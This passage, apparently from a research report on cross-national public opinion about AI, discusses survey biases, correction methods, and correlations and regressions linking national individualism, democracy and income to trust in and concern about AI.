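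The link between individualism and extreme answers is less certain than its link with agreement bias. Smith and colleagues cite a study of managers in 38 countries that found more extreme answers in individualist countries, but Van Dijk and colleagues found no link. If the link exists, it would exaggerate support for regulation in individualist countries where most people favour rules, partly offsetting agreement bias. Reporting the share of people on each side of the midpoint avoids most of this problem, while reporting only the share who "strongly agree" makes it worse.

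Middle answers are a particular concern for Japan, where they were more common than in any other of Harzing's 26 countries. In Poushter and colleagues' data, 55 per cent of Japanese respondents said they were equally concerned and excited about AI. That may partly reflect a habit of choosing the middle option, but it may also be a real opinion, since 53 per cent of Germans gave the same answer.

Self-ratings are also hard to compare across countries because people judge themselves against their compatriots. A Japanese respondent who calls herself independent may mean that she is independent for a Japanese person. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, found that experts considered East Asians more collectivist than North Americans, but people's self-ratings did not show this. The expected difference grew when the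 researchers changed the group people compared themselves with.

Questions about AI can have the same problem. The statement "I am cautious about sharing information with AI" prompts people to compare themselves with friends and colleagues. If everyone in a country is cautious, people of average caution may choose the middle of the scale, and the national average will hide the difference the researcher wants to measure. Answers depend less on local standards when the question is whether someone would upload a medical record to a chatbot.

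### Translation

The word "regulation" may change meaning in translation. In Chinese, *jianguan* suggests supervision by an authority, while *guifan* suggests setting standards, and a Chinese respondent might well want one more than the other. Answer options also vary between translations. Some label the second point on a scale "agree", while others use the weaker "somewhat agree".

Using an English questionnaire in every country can hide real differences between countries, and it excludes most people in many of them. Harzing reports that countries differed less when respondents answered in English than when they answered in their native language, although English reduced the differences less on 7-point scales than on 5-point scales.

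Researchers who ask several questions about one attitude can check whether the questions measure it in the same way in every country, a property called measurement invariance. The weakest form requires the same questions to group together in each country. A stricter form requires each question to be as closely related to the attitude in one country as in another. Comparing national averages also requires that people with the same attitude give the same answers on average, wherever they live. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that value scales from the World Values Survey fail the first two tests outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Measurement invariance therefore matters for individualism indices built from such data as well as for measures of AI attitudes. Researchers cannot run these tests on a single question, such as whether AI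 is good or bad for humanity.

### Who answers the survey

Two of the largest surveys produced seemingly opposite results on whether people in richer or poorer countries know more about AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 64 per cent of people in emerging economies claimed some knowledge of it, compared with 46 per cent in advanced economies. Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between income per head and the share who had heard a lot. Part of the reason may be that people apply different standards when judging whether they have "knowledge" of AI. The surveys also reached different people, as Gillespie and colleagues used online panels, while Poushter and colleagues conducted most of their surveys by telephone or face to face.

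Online panels miss people without internet access, so in poorer countries they contain too many urban and educated people. For an AI survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) used its KnowledgePanel in the United States but drew other countries' samples from online panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web. It then adjusted the results to match each country's population on characteristics such as demographics. If educated villagers with smartphones think differently from neighbours who have never been online, such adjustments cannot correct for the difference.

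Having too many heavy internet users in a sample can greatly distort its measure of attitudes to AI. In Greece, Poushter and colleagues found that 20 per cent of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else. If the share of constant users in a Greek sample were 30 percentage points too high, the survey would underestimate concern by almost 10 points unless the researchers corrected for internet use. Poorer countries tend to be more collectivist, so panels that overstate their publics' enthusiasm for AI also make b for trust too negative.

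Missing answers can distort comparisons between countries, even when the samples are good. In the surveys by Poushter and colleagues, 29 per cent of Germans and 19 per cent of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, but 26 per cent of Indians did not answer, compared with 1 per cent of Germans. Counting only those who answered reduces the gap from 10 percentage points to less than 4. The interview method also matters, because people skip questions much less often online than when they speak to an interviewer, according to the Pew Research Center. It is better to offer a separate answer for people who have not heard of AI, as the World Values Survey does, than to force them to guess.

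### Guarded answers under authoritarian rule

People who fear their government may hide their criticism of it. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many do. They show half the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements, and show the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement.

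Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four such experiments in China. Support for the regime was about 25 percentage points higher when they asked directly. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, found a much smaller gap in Russia. They estimated Putin's support in early 2015 at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the direct answer. Fear therefore distorts answers by different amounts in different authoritarian countries, so it would be wrong to apply the same correction to all of them.

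Neither study included questions about AI. The distortion is probably greatest for questions about police cameras or trust in the government to regulate AI, and smaller for questions about chatbots. Since many authoritarian countries score low on individualism, the distortion could make people in collectivist countries look more accepting of surveillance than they are.

List experiments are less precise than direct questions. With 2,000 respondents and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements people choose, a list experiment's margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a direct question. List experiments are useful for checking one or two sensitive questions, but too imprecise to detect small differences between countries.

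### Remedies

**Balanced scales** contain as many statements against AI rules as in favour of them. Agreement bias then cancels out if it is equally strong for both kinds of statement, as in the last row of the invented example. A survey with room for only one question can give a random half of respondents the opposite statement. Opposite statements need simple wording because double negatives confuse people.

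**Forced choices** prevent people from agreeing with everything. Researchers can ask people to choose between strict rules with slower progress and looser rules with faster progress, and an experiment in seven countries has already used forced choices about AI rules. Ranking works similarly, and Harzing reports that it completely eliminated both agreement bias and differences in the use of extreme and middle answers, whereas moving from a 5-point to a 7-point scale did little to reduce agreement bias. But rankings only show relative preferences, so two countries can both rank AI rules third among their priorities even if people in one want them far more.

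Other question formats are also biased. In Schwartz's values questionnaire, respondents read a description of a person and rate how similar they are to that person. Smith and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and found that this format also produced a kind of agreement bias. It was strongest in cultures that valued self-reliance and consistency, whereas bias on ordinary agree/disagree scales was strongest in cultures that valued harmony and similarity. Changing the format can therefore change which countries have inflated scores.

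**Anchoring questions** help researchers adjust for respondents' differing standards. Respondents first rate an invented person, for example someone who lets a chatbot plan holidays but would never show it a bank statement. If respondents in one country rate that person's trust in AI as high and those in another rate it as low, researchers know that the two groups use the scale differently and can adjust people's ratings of themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) found in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* that Chinese respondents reported more influence on their government than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the adjustment. The method assumes that people understand the description in the same way and judge themselves by the standard they apply to the invented person.

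**Within-person differences** compare each person's answers to different questions. A researcher might subtract a person's support for rules on medicines and cars from their support for rules on AI. If agreement bias adds equally to all these answers, the subtraction removes it. Removing a general liking for strict rules in the same way helps test whether culture affects views of AI in particular. However, the difference doesn't show how much regulation people want overall.

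A related technique subtracts each person's average answer and divides by the spread of their answers. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) applied it to 36 ratings per person and noted that it removes differences between people's average ratings by design. The technique is unsuitable for a survey with only favourable statements about AI, because it would remove real enthusiasm along with the bias. The average should come from questions on a wide range of unrelated topics.

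Some researchers would leave agreement bias in the data because they consider a habit of agreeing part of a culture. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers should always estimate the bias, but that whether to remove it depends on what they are studying. For the claim about AI, removing it makes more sense, because a culture that encourages people to say yes to interviewers can change their survey answers without changing whether they want rules for AI.

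## Comparing countries on trust and worry before any controls

People in rich, mostly individualist countries trust AI less than people in poorer, more collectivist ones. They also worry about it more, but that difference is much smaller and has more exceptions. Both patterns come from comparing national averages with no controls, so they give only a first estimate of b.

### The newest surveys

Poushter and colleagues asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. They surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. Interviewers phoned people in 13 countries and visited them in 10, while Australians and Americans were surveyed through standing panels. In the median country, 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 42 per cent equally concerned and excited,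 and 16 per cent mainly excited. Only in South Korea and Israel were more people mainly excited than mainly concerned. They also asked how much people had heard or read about AI, and in the median country 34 per cent said a lot, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing.

In a newer survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent mainly concerned and 9 per cent mainly excited.

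The largest study of trust is the 47-country online survey by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, partly funded by the accounting firm KPMG. Its 48,340 respondents, about a thousand in each country, took part between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four topics: AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in hiring and promotion. They measured trust by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to rely on a system's output and to give it information. Overall, 46 per cent were at least somewhat willing to trust AI, ranging from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. The share varied much less by topic, with 52 per cent willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42 per cent in hiring.

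Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth in a yearly series, found that about as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and many said both. People in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely than others to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

The table gives the results for the ten countries in both Poushter and colleagues' survey and the earlier table of individualism scores. The last column is the average answer in the study by Gillespie and colleagues.

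| Country | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Heard a lot about AI | Trust in AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 47% | 3.8 |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 45% | 3.9 |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 22% | 4.4 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 41% | 3.9 |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | 30% | 4.6 |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 51% | 3.5 |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 53% | 3.5 |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 17% | 5.3 |
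| India | 19% | 16% | 14% | 5.2 |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 21% | 4.1 |

### Countries differ more in hope than in fear

Gillespie and colleagues used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide their countries into advanced and emerging economies. In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI and 84 per cent accepted it, compared with 39 and 65 per cent in advanced economies. The online panels may explain part of the difference, since 87 per cent of the Indian respondents had a university degree, but the difference remained when the researchers controlled for age and education.

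Worry differs much less. In the same study, 64 per cent of people in advanced economies felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 56 per cent in emerging ones. When the researchers listed specific risks, such as hacking or job losses, the two groups were about equally concerned (79 and 78 per cent). Data from Poushter and colleagues look similar. If Indonesia and Kenya count as emerging economies, the median share of people who are mainly concerned is 37 per cent in advanced economies and 32 per cent in emerging ones.

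The main difference between emerging and advanced economies is in optimism, which 82 per cent of people felt in emerging economies and 61 per cent in advanced ones. People in emerging economies were also more likely to expect benefits from AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may be more useful where it fills gaps, for example where doctors are scarce. That explanation doesn't involve individualism, and it fits the results better than the autonomy argument, because if individualists saw AI as a threat, the largest difference should be in worry.

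### Countries that break the pattern

South Korea, Israel and India have the three lowest shares of people who are mainly concerned about AI, even though South Korea and Israel are rich. Among advanced economies, trust is highest in Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore, where about half the population or more is willing to trust AI. Among emerging economies, Poland is as wary as many rich countries, at 41 per cent.

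Brazil is harder to classify because it is fairly collectivist on Hofstede's original index, yet Brazilians are nearly as concerned about AI as Americans and trust it much more. The share of Brazilians who felt worried rose from 49 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024. Ipsos's favourable picture of Latin America and the high concern that Poushter and colleagues found in Brazil may both be right, since people can expect a lot from AI and also fear it.

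Pairs of countries with similar individualism scores are a simple check on the cultural explanation, because culture in this sense cannot account for a difference between them:

- **Japan and the United States.** The newest index puts them almost level, but 50 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, against 28 per cent of Japanese.
- **Greece and South Korea.** They score 47 and 48 on the map of the newest index by the Institute for Futures Studies. In Greece 47 per cent were mainly concerned, and in South Korea 16 per cent, a gap nearly as wide as the whole range among the 25 countries.
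- **Norway and Finland.** Hofstede's original scores are 69 and 63, as listed in AFS-USA's *Hofstede’s Dimension Values Around the World*, a handout from a student exchange organisation. Average trust in AI is 4.4 in Norway and 3.2 in Finland, as large a gap as the one between China and the United States.

How worried Japan appears also depends heavily on the question. Japan seems relaxed in the survey by Poushter and colleagues, where more than half of Japanese respondents chose the middle answer. But when Gillespie and colleagues asked about worry on its own, 70 per cent of Japanese respondents said they were worried, and only Finland trusted AI less. A researcher could therefore cite Japan as an example of either a calm or a wary East Asian public, depending on the survey.

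### A rank correlation worked through

A correlation uses all the countries at once, which is fairer than picking pairs. With so few countries, it is easiest to follow with ranks. Each country gets a rank for individualism (1 for the most individualist) and a rank for concern (1 for the most concerned). Countries with the same score share the average of their ranks, so the United States and Italy both get 1.5 for concern. If d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries, then

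rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n × (n² − 1)]

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Country | Rank, original Hofstede | Rank, newest index | Rank, concern | d², original | d², newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Italy | 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 |
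| Germany | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| South Africa | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 | 6.25 |
| India | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Japan | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Brazil | 8 | 6 | 3 | 25 | 9 |
| Nigeria | 9 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 | 6.25 |
| **Sum** | | | | **45.5** | **74** |

This gives 1 − 6 × 45.5 / 990 = 0.72 for the original index and 1 − 6 × 74 / 990 = 0.55 for the newest index.

In a sample of ten countries, two unrelated measures will often show some correlation by chance. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, a correlation between ranks must exceed about 0.65 in either direction, and an ordinary correlation, calculated from the scores themselves, must exceed about 0.63. On both measures, the correlation is significant for the original index but not for the newest one. The ordinary correlations are 0.65 for the original and 0.49 for the newest. Even the significant one is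 very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.91, so the true relation could be almost nothing or very strong.

Single countries also have a large effect on the rank correlation. Brazil is eighth in individualism but third in concern, which lowers the correlation and accounts for more than half of the sum of d² for the original index. South Korea raises the correlation because it is last on both lists.

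| Countries | Original Hofstede | Newest index | Threshold for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Without Brazil | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Without South Korea | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The original index appears to predict concern almost perfectly when Brazil is excluded, but the result is no longer significant when South Korea is excluded. There is no good reason to drop either country, and the result doesn't establish much because it depends so heavily on a single country.

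Leaving out people who gave the middle answer, 64 per cent of Japanese and 63 per cent of Germans leaned towards concern, so these countries look less relaxed than before. Ranking the ten countries by this share gives a correlation of 0.62 with the original index and 0.63 with the newest one. The two indices now give similar results, and both correlations fall just short of the threshold.

Adding Argentina, Australia, Canada, France, Mexico and the Netherlands, whose original scores AFS-USA also lists, gives the original index a significant rank correlation of 0.62 across 16 countries. Adding France, Greece, Hungary and Sweden lowers the newest index's correlation to 0.32 across 14 countries, which is not significant. Sweden scores highest on the newest index, but fewer than a third of Swedes were mainly concerned.

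### The same test for trust

A different index predicts best when the outcome is trust rather than concern. The comparison below also includes the revised Hofstede scores, so it leaves out the United Kingdom, which has no revised score in the earlier table. All figures are rank correlations across the remaining nine countries, corrected for ties.

| Individualism index | Correlation with concern | Correlation with trust |
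|---|---|---|
| Original Hofstede | 0.74 | −0.44 |
| Newest index | 0.56 | −0.94 |
| Revised Hofstede (Minkov–Kaasa) | 0.15 | −0.96 |

With the original scores, individualist countries are clearly more worried about AI, but their lower trust could be due to chance. With the revised scores, they trust AI much less but are hardly more worried. Both results come from the same surveys of the same nine countries, so the main finding of a paper on culture and AI could depend on which scores it used.

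The result for concern is the less believable of the two. *Individualism–Collectivism* warns that errors in Hofstede's original scores for English-speaking and East Asian countries can considerably bias research findings. These errors are a serious problem here because Americans are among the most concerned people in the survey and South Koreans are the least concerned. Correcting the scores moves both countries towards the middle and weakens the correlation.

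The result for trust is more robust. Across 28 of the 47 countries in the study by Gillespie and colleagues, none of them in Eastern Europe or the Middle East, the ordinary correlation between trust and the original index is −0.49. Across 20 countries with scores on the newest index, including several in Eastern Europe, it is −0.74, or −0.59 without India and Nigeria. All three correlations are significant and negative, but the size of the relation remains uncertain.

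The autonomy and institutional-trust arguments both predict a negative b for trust. Agreement bias and online panels would also produce a negative b if culture had no effect, and we would expect one if people in poorer countries had more to gain from AI.

### Evidence from before ChatGPT

Earlier data give a similar picture. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews that Pew conducted with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Pew asked whether the development of AI had been mostly a good or a bad thing for society. Of those who chose one or the other, 65 per cent said good, ranging from 43 per cent in France to 85 per cent in India.

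The economies fell roughly into two groups. India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Sweden and Italy were favourable, averaging 78 per cent after adjustment for differences between respondents. A second group, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Brazil, Russia and Malaysia, averaged 55 per cent. This is only partly a division between East and West. Malaysia, at 54 per cent, was far less favourable than neighbouring Singapore, at 83 per cent, and Sweden was as favourable as Spain.

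The table of individualism scores includes eight of the 20 economies. Among these eight, the rank correlation between individualism and a good opinion of AI is −0.43 on the original index and −0.81 on the newest one, similar to the results for trust in 2025. But adding France, Malaysia, Sweden and Taiwan weakens the correlation on the newest index to −0.50, which is no longer significant.

Rice and Wu also found that the country people lived in accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation among individuals, or 5 per cent after controlling for characteristics such as age, education and trust in institutions. No national characteristic, whether culture, income or type of government, could explain more than that in their data. A correlation between national averages can still be very high, because averaging removes the differences among individuals. In Greece, for example, 59 per cent of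 people over 50 were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, compared with 18 per cent of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the gap between any two of the 25 countries.

### What a raw correlation can and cannot show

Before any controls, people in more individualist countries trust AI less, which is a pattern to explain and evidence against any theory that predicts the opposite. There may be no pattern to explain for worry, because its correlation with individualism is weak on the newer indices and depends on a few countries.

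Comparing countries over time can also show whether the pattern lasts. Opinions of AI have changed quickly. The share of Japanese willing to rely on AI fell from 43 to 21 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about it rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. Among Americans under 30 it rose from 31 to 55 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026). Individualism changes far too slowly to have caused these shifts. However, the order of countries has hardly changed. Across the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, average willingness to rely on AI in 2022 correlates at 0.92 with the same measure in 2024. Some stable difference between countries, possibly culture, keeps some publics more trusting than others.

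Income, which also changes slowly, could explain the pattern just as well. Nigeria, India and South Africa are the most trusting of the ten countries in the example, but they are also the poorest, and they rank at or near the bottom of both newer indices of individualism. The correlation of −0.94 between individualism and trust therefore can't separate the effect of collectivism from that of poverty, and more precise surveys of the same countries would not help.

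The significance thresholds assume that countries are independent, but Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia share a language, much of their history and many of their news stories about AI. They are closer to one or two observations than to four, so the real thresholds are higher than the standard ones. Results that only just pass, such as the 0.65 for concern, probably should not count as significant.

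## Controlling for income, regime type and experience with AI

To separate the effect of individualism on trust in AI from that of income, researchers need to compare countries with the same income and see whether people in the more individualist ones still trust AI less. Few countries have exactly the same income, so researchers have to adjust for it statistically.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together after a researcher removes what each shares with a third. To control for income, the researcher predicts each country's individualism from its income and records how far the actual score is above or below the prediction, then does the same for trust in AI. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of differences. If it is negative, countries that are more individualist than their income predicts also tend to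 trust AI less than their income predicts.

A formula gives the same result directly from the ordinary correlations. If I stands for individualism, T for trust and Y for income, then

partial correlation = [r(I,T) − r(I,Y) × r(T,Y)] / √{[1 − r(I,Y)²] × [1 − r(T,Y)²]}

Suppose individualism and trust correlate at −0.6, individualism and income at 0.7, and income and trust at −0.7. Multiplying the last two gives −0.49, the correlation between individualism and trust if income were the only link between them. Subtracting that from −0.6 leaves −0.11, and dividing by 0.51 gives a partial correlation of about −0.22, so income accounts for most of the original correlation.

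A correlation of −0.22 across 42 countries is hard to distinguish from zero, because its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.49 to 0.10. A study would need about 170 countries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and the largest AI survey covers 47.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of individualism index. Income correlates at 0.62 with Hofstede's original scores and at 0.80 with the newest index. Replacing only the 0.7 in the example with these figures gives partial correlations of −0.30 and −0.09, respectively.

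Even the remaining −0.22 need not be an effect of culture. Suppose that prosperity in a broad sense, including good schools and hospitals, lowers trust, and that income per head is an imperfect measure of it, with a correlation of 0.90. If prosperity correlated at about 0.77 with individualism and −0.77 with trust, and culture had no effect, the three correlations would be the same as in the example, and controlling for income would still leave −0.22.

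Regression can adjust for several controls at once. The estimate of b then depends only on the part of individualism that the controls can't predict.

### A test with 47 countries

Kiss and Rosa-García come closest to testing the claim about trust, although their main interest was democracy and they added individualism only as a check. They used national averages from the online survey by Gillespie and colleagues and studied three outcomes:

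- acceptance, from one question about how far people accept or approve of a use of AI
- perceived trustworthiness, from nine items about whether AI systems are, for example, accurate and safe
- trust, from seven items about relying on AI systems, sharing information with them and trusting them

The acceptance question did not concern surveillance. The survey also included questions on regulation, but Kiss and Rosa-García did not analyse the answers, so their results provide no evidence about support for regulation.

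They measured regime type with the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research firm. It combines 60 indicators of elections, the working of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties into a score from 0 to 10. Because political culture is one of the five parts, controlling for the index also partly controls for culture.

The first of two sets of controls contained income per head and, for the respondents, the share of women, average age and four levels of education. The second contained three measures of experience with AI, which Kiss and Rosa-García call AI literacy: how much people know about AI, how capable they feel of using it, and how many have had training.

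On its own, democracy had standardised coefficients of −0.70 for acceptance, −0.77 for trustworthiness and −0.69 for trust. With both sets of controls, these shrank to −0.24, −0.30 and −0.17, and the coefficient for trust was no longer significant. A country five points more democratic on the 10-point index scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on the outcome scales.

Democracy also explained part of the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. People in emerging economies scored 0.64 points higher. Controlling for democracy reduced the gap to 0.35 points, and adding all the other controls reduced it to 0.12, which was not significant.

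Kiss and Rosa-García then added the Minkov–Kaasa individualism index, which reduced the sample to 42 countries. The table shows the standardised coefficients for individualism and democracy from regressions that include both. An asterisk marks significance at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Other controls | Individualism | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | None | −0.42* | −0.57* |
| | Income and demographics | −0.25 | −0.37 |
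| | Also experience with AI | +0.03 | −0.35* |
| Trustworthiness | None | −0.54* | −0.48* |
| | Income and demographics | −0.46* | −0.30 |
| | Also experience with AI | −0.21 | −0.26* |
| Trust | None | −0.51* | −0.44* |
| | Income and demographics | −0.46* | −0.29 |
| | Also experience with AI | −0.14 | −0.25 |

Kiss and Rosa-García conclude that their findings on democracy hold when they account for culture. That is mostly right, but in the middle rows culture clearly still predicts attitudes to AI, which someone who read only the abstract might miss. Among countries with similar incomes, demographics and levels of democracy, the more individualist ones trusted AI less and thought it less trustworthy. In those rows, individualism is significant for both outcomes and democracy for neither.

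Even the first row for each outcome controls for democracy, so the table does not show the raw association. If culture affects these outcomes partly through democracy, every figure in the individualism column understates culture's effect.

The evidence that culture predicts acceptance is much weaker. The coefficient of −0.25 just misses significance, and the final coefficient is practically zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.22. The final interval for trust runs from about −0.43 to 0.15, so a moderate effect remains possible. The final interval for trustworthiness runs from −0.42 to almost exactly zero.

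### What happens when experience enters

The largest change comes in the last step, when the regression adds experience with AI. The coefficient on individualism for trust shrinks from −0.46 to −0.14, and the difference in trust associated with one standard deviation of individualism shrinks from about 0.2 points to less than 0.1 on the 7-point scale. Whether culture matters for trust therefore depends mostly on how to interpret this step.

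The individualism coefficient lost significance because it got smaller. Adding controls often makes an estimate less precise, which alone can remove significance, but here the standard error fell at every step for all three outcomes because the controls explained so much of the variation.

The last row is the right one if experience with AI is a confounder. People in many emerging economies use AI more and have had more training in it. They may trust it because they are familiar with it, and may just happen to live in collectivist countries. But a confounder has to influence culture as well as attitudes, and AI courses taken in 2024 cannot have influenced individualism scores from surveys that predate ChatGPT. Experience could still be a proxy for an older cause of both, such as a young population or rapid growth, to the extent that the other controls miss it.

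Experience could instead be a mediator. People in a collectivist country may take up a new technology sooner once their relatives and colleagues use it, and then come to trust it. If so, the last row understates the effect of culture, and −0.46 is the better estimate. About two thirds of the effect on trust and all of the effect on acceptance would then come through experience.

Trust may also lead to experience, since people who trust AI are more likely to try it and sign up for a course on it. Controlling for experience would then remove some of the differences in trust that the study is meant to explain.

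Second, the measures of experience are self-reported and come from the same questionnaire as the outcomes. Agreement bias or an online panel full of enthusiasts could raise both. If so, the last step also removes some of this distortion, which would be a reason to prefer the smaller coefficient even if experience is a mediator. The distortion may also explain why experience predicts so well. Democracy and the three measures of experience together account for 88 per cent of the variation in acceptance, compared with 78 per cent for democracy, income and demographics.

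To decide between these readings, researchers could measure experience with a knowledge test or companies' usage records, and check whether it is higher in collectivist countries than in equally rich individualist ones. If it isn't, experience cannot be a mediator. They could also offer AI training to randomly chosen people and see whether it raises trust. Until then, the fairest summary is that b for trust lies between −0.46 and −0.14 among equally democratic countries, with a wide margin of error at both ends.

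### Other evidence on democracy

Two other studies also found less enthusiasm for AI in more democratic countries. One is Howell's *WEIRD?* (2025), named after psychologists' acronym for the societies they study most (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). It used a 2023 survey of 22,816 adults under 75 in 31 countries, conducted mostly face to face in India and online elsewhere (Ipsos, *AI is making the world more nervous*).

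People in countries with more education and higher incomes trusted AI less, claimed to understand it less and expected less change from it. Democracy and "Westernness" also significantly predicted less positive attitudes. In a summary of the results, Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, calls democracy the most reliable predictor. Within countries, however, people with more education and income generally trusted AI more.

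*European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies* (Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2021 online survey of 4,006 people in eight European countries. It classed Italy, Poland and Romania as flawed democracies and France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden as full ones. Approval of AI in ten sectors averaged 3.85 on a 5-point scale in the flawed democracies and 3.54 in the full ones. Awareness of AI did not differ significantly between the two groups.

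Their abstract reports no significant difference in trust in "AI solutions" between flawed and full democracies, but the detailed results show a small and highly significant one (4.02 in flawed democracies and 3.91 in full ones). These "solutions" are safeguards such as laws, certificates and independent monitoring, and respondents rated how important each was for increasing their trust. The result is therefore evidence about support for regulation, not about trust in AI.

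The three studies offer different explanations:

- Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque government get used to decisions nobody explains, defer to authority and come to justify the system they live under. They may then mind less that AI is opaque too.
- Howell suggests that people in Western democracies rely on formal institutions where others rely on family and friends. In 2023 they saw a new technology without rules and held back.
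- Pham and colleagues suggest that citizens of full democracies expect more accountability and know more about risks such as bias, while AI appeals to people in flawed democracies as a remedy for weak institutions.

None of the studies tested its explanation directly, and some of the evidence fits poorly with the one Pham and colleagues give. People in the flawed democracies trusted governments, universities, companies and other bodies slightly more than people in the full democracies did (3.82 against 3.64), which is odd if they want AI to make up for those bodies' failings. The two groups also didn't differ in awareness of AI, which fits poorly too, though the survey asked about AI's uses and not its risks.

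Howell's explanation has some indirect support. *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation* (Howell, 2025) found that people in European Union countries were about 6 per cent more confident that AI companies would protect their data, while people in more democratic countries were less confident. Howell attributes the higher confidence in the EU to its data protection law. But EU countries share much besides that law, and a comparison at one point in time cannot show that the law raised confidence. A stronger test would be whether trust in AI grows faster in the EU than elsewhere as the EU's AI Act takes effect.

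She also argues that people outside the West were not simply unaware of AI, because the survey sampled those most likely to have come across it. But such samples may exaggerate the gap between countries.

Neither Howell nor Pham and colleagues used an individualism index, which is an important limitation for testing the cultural explanation. "Westernness" is no substitute for one, since Japan scores about as high as the United States on the newest index. The reliance on institutions that Howell describes is also close to individualism, because trusting strangers nearly as much as relatives is a component of that index. The apparent effect of democracy in these studies may partly be an effect of culture.

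The agreement between the three studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them measured democracy with the EIU's index. However, Kiss and Rosa-García got similar results with two other indices, from the research groups Freedom House and V-Dem. With the Freedom House scores, the link between democracy and lower trust even remained significant after all the controls. Guarded answers in authoritarian countries may also exaggerate the effect of regime type.

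### Too many predictors for too few countries

The last row for each outcome in the table comes from a regression across 42 countries. It has twelve predictors: individualism, democracy, income, six demographic measures and three measures of experience. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases per predictor, which would allow only four predictors here.

A model with twelve predictors and 42 countries risks overfitting, that is, fitting chance features of the data rather than real patterns. Even twelve sets of random numbers would account for 29 per cent of the variation among 42 countries on average (12/41). Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that their sample limits how many controls they can use.

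Overfitting does not account for their results as a whole. The twelve predictors explain 85 per cent of the variation in trust, and 79 per cent after a standard correction for the number of predictors, so something among the twelve is closely related to trust. But estimating b requires working out which predictor accounts for the variation, which is harder.

Overlapping predictors make this harder. Suppose individualism and democracy correlate at 0.8, and their correlations with trust are −0.65 and −0.60 respectively. A regression on both gives standardised coefficients of −0.47 for individualism and −0.22 for democracy, so individualism appears to be twice as important. If the two correlations with trust were swapped, democracy would appear to be twice as important instead. With only 42 countries, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 between the two correlations.

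A few countries can also have a large influence on the results. Kiss and Rosa-García repeated the analysis without four outliers: China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. With all controls, the coefficient for democracy went from −0.24 to −0.36 for acceptance and from −0.17 to −0.29 for trust, so including the four had masked some of the association among the other countries. This makes the result for democracy more believable, but it also shows that less than a tenth of the sample can change the estimates substantially. Only two of the four have individualism scores in the study's data, so the smaller sample of 42 already excluded the other two.

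### Countries that share a history

Other countries, like the English-speaking ones, also fail to count as separate pieces of evidence, because countries everywhere copy their neighbours and inherit customs from common ancestors. For example, a custom that arose once and spread through the Spanish empire now appears in many Latin American countries.

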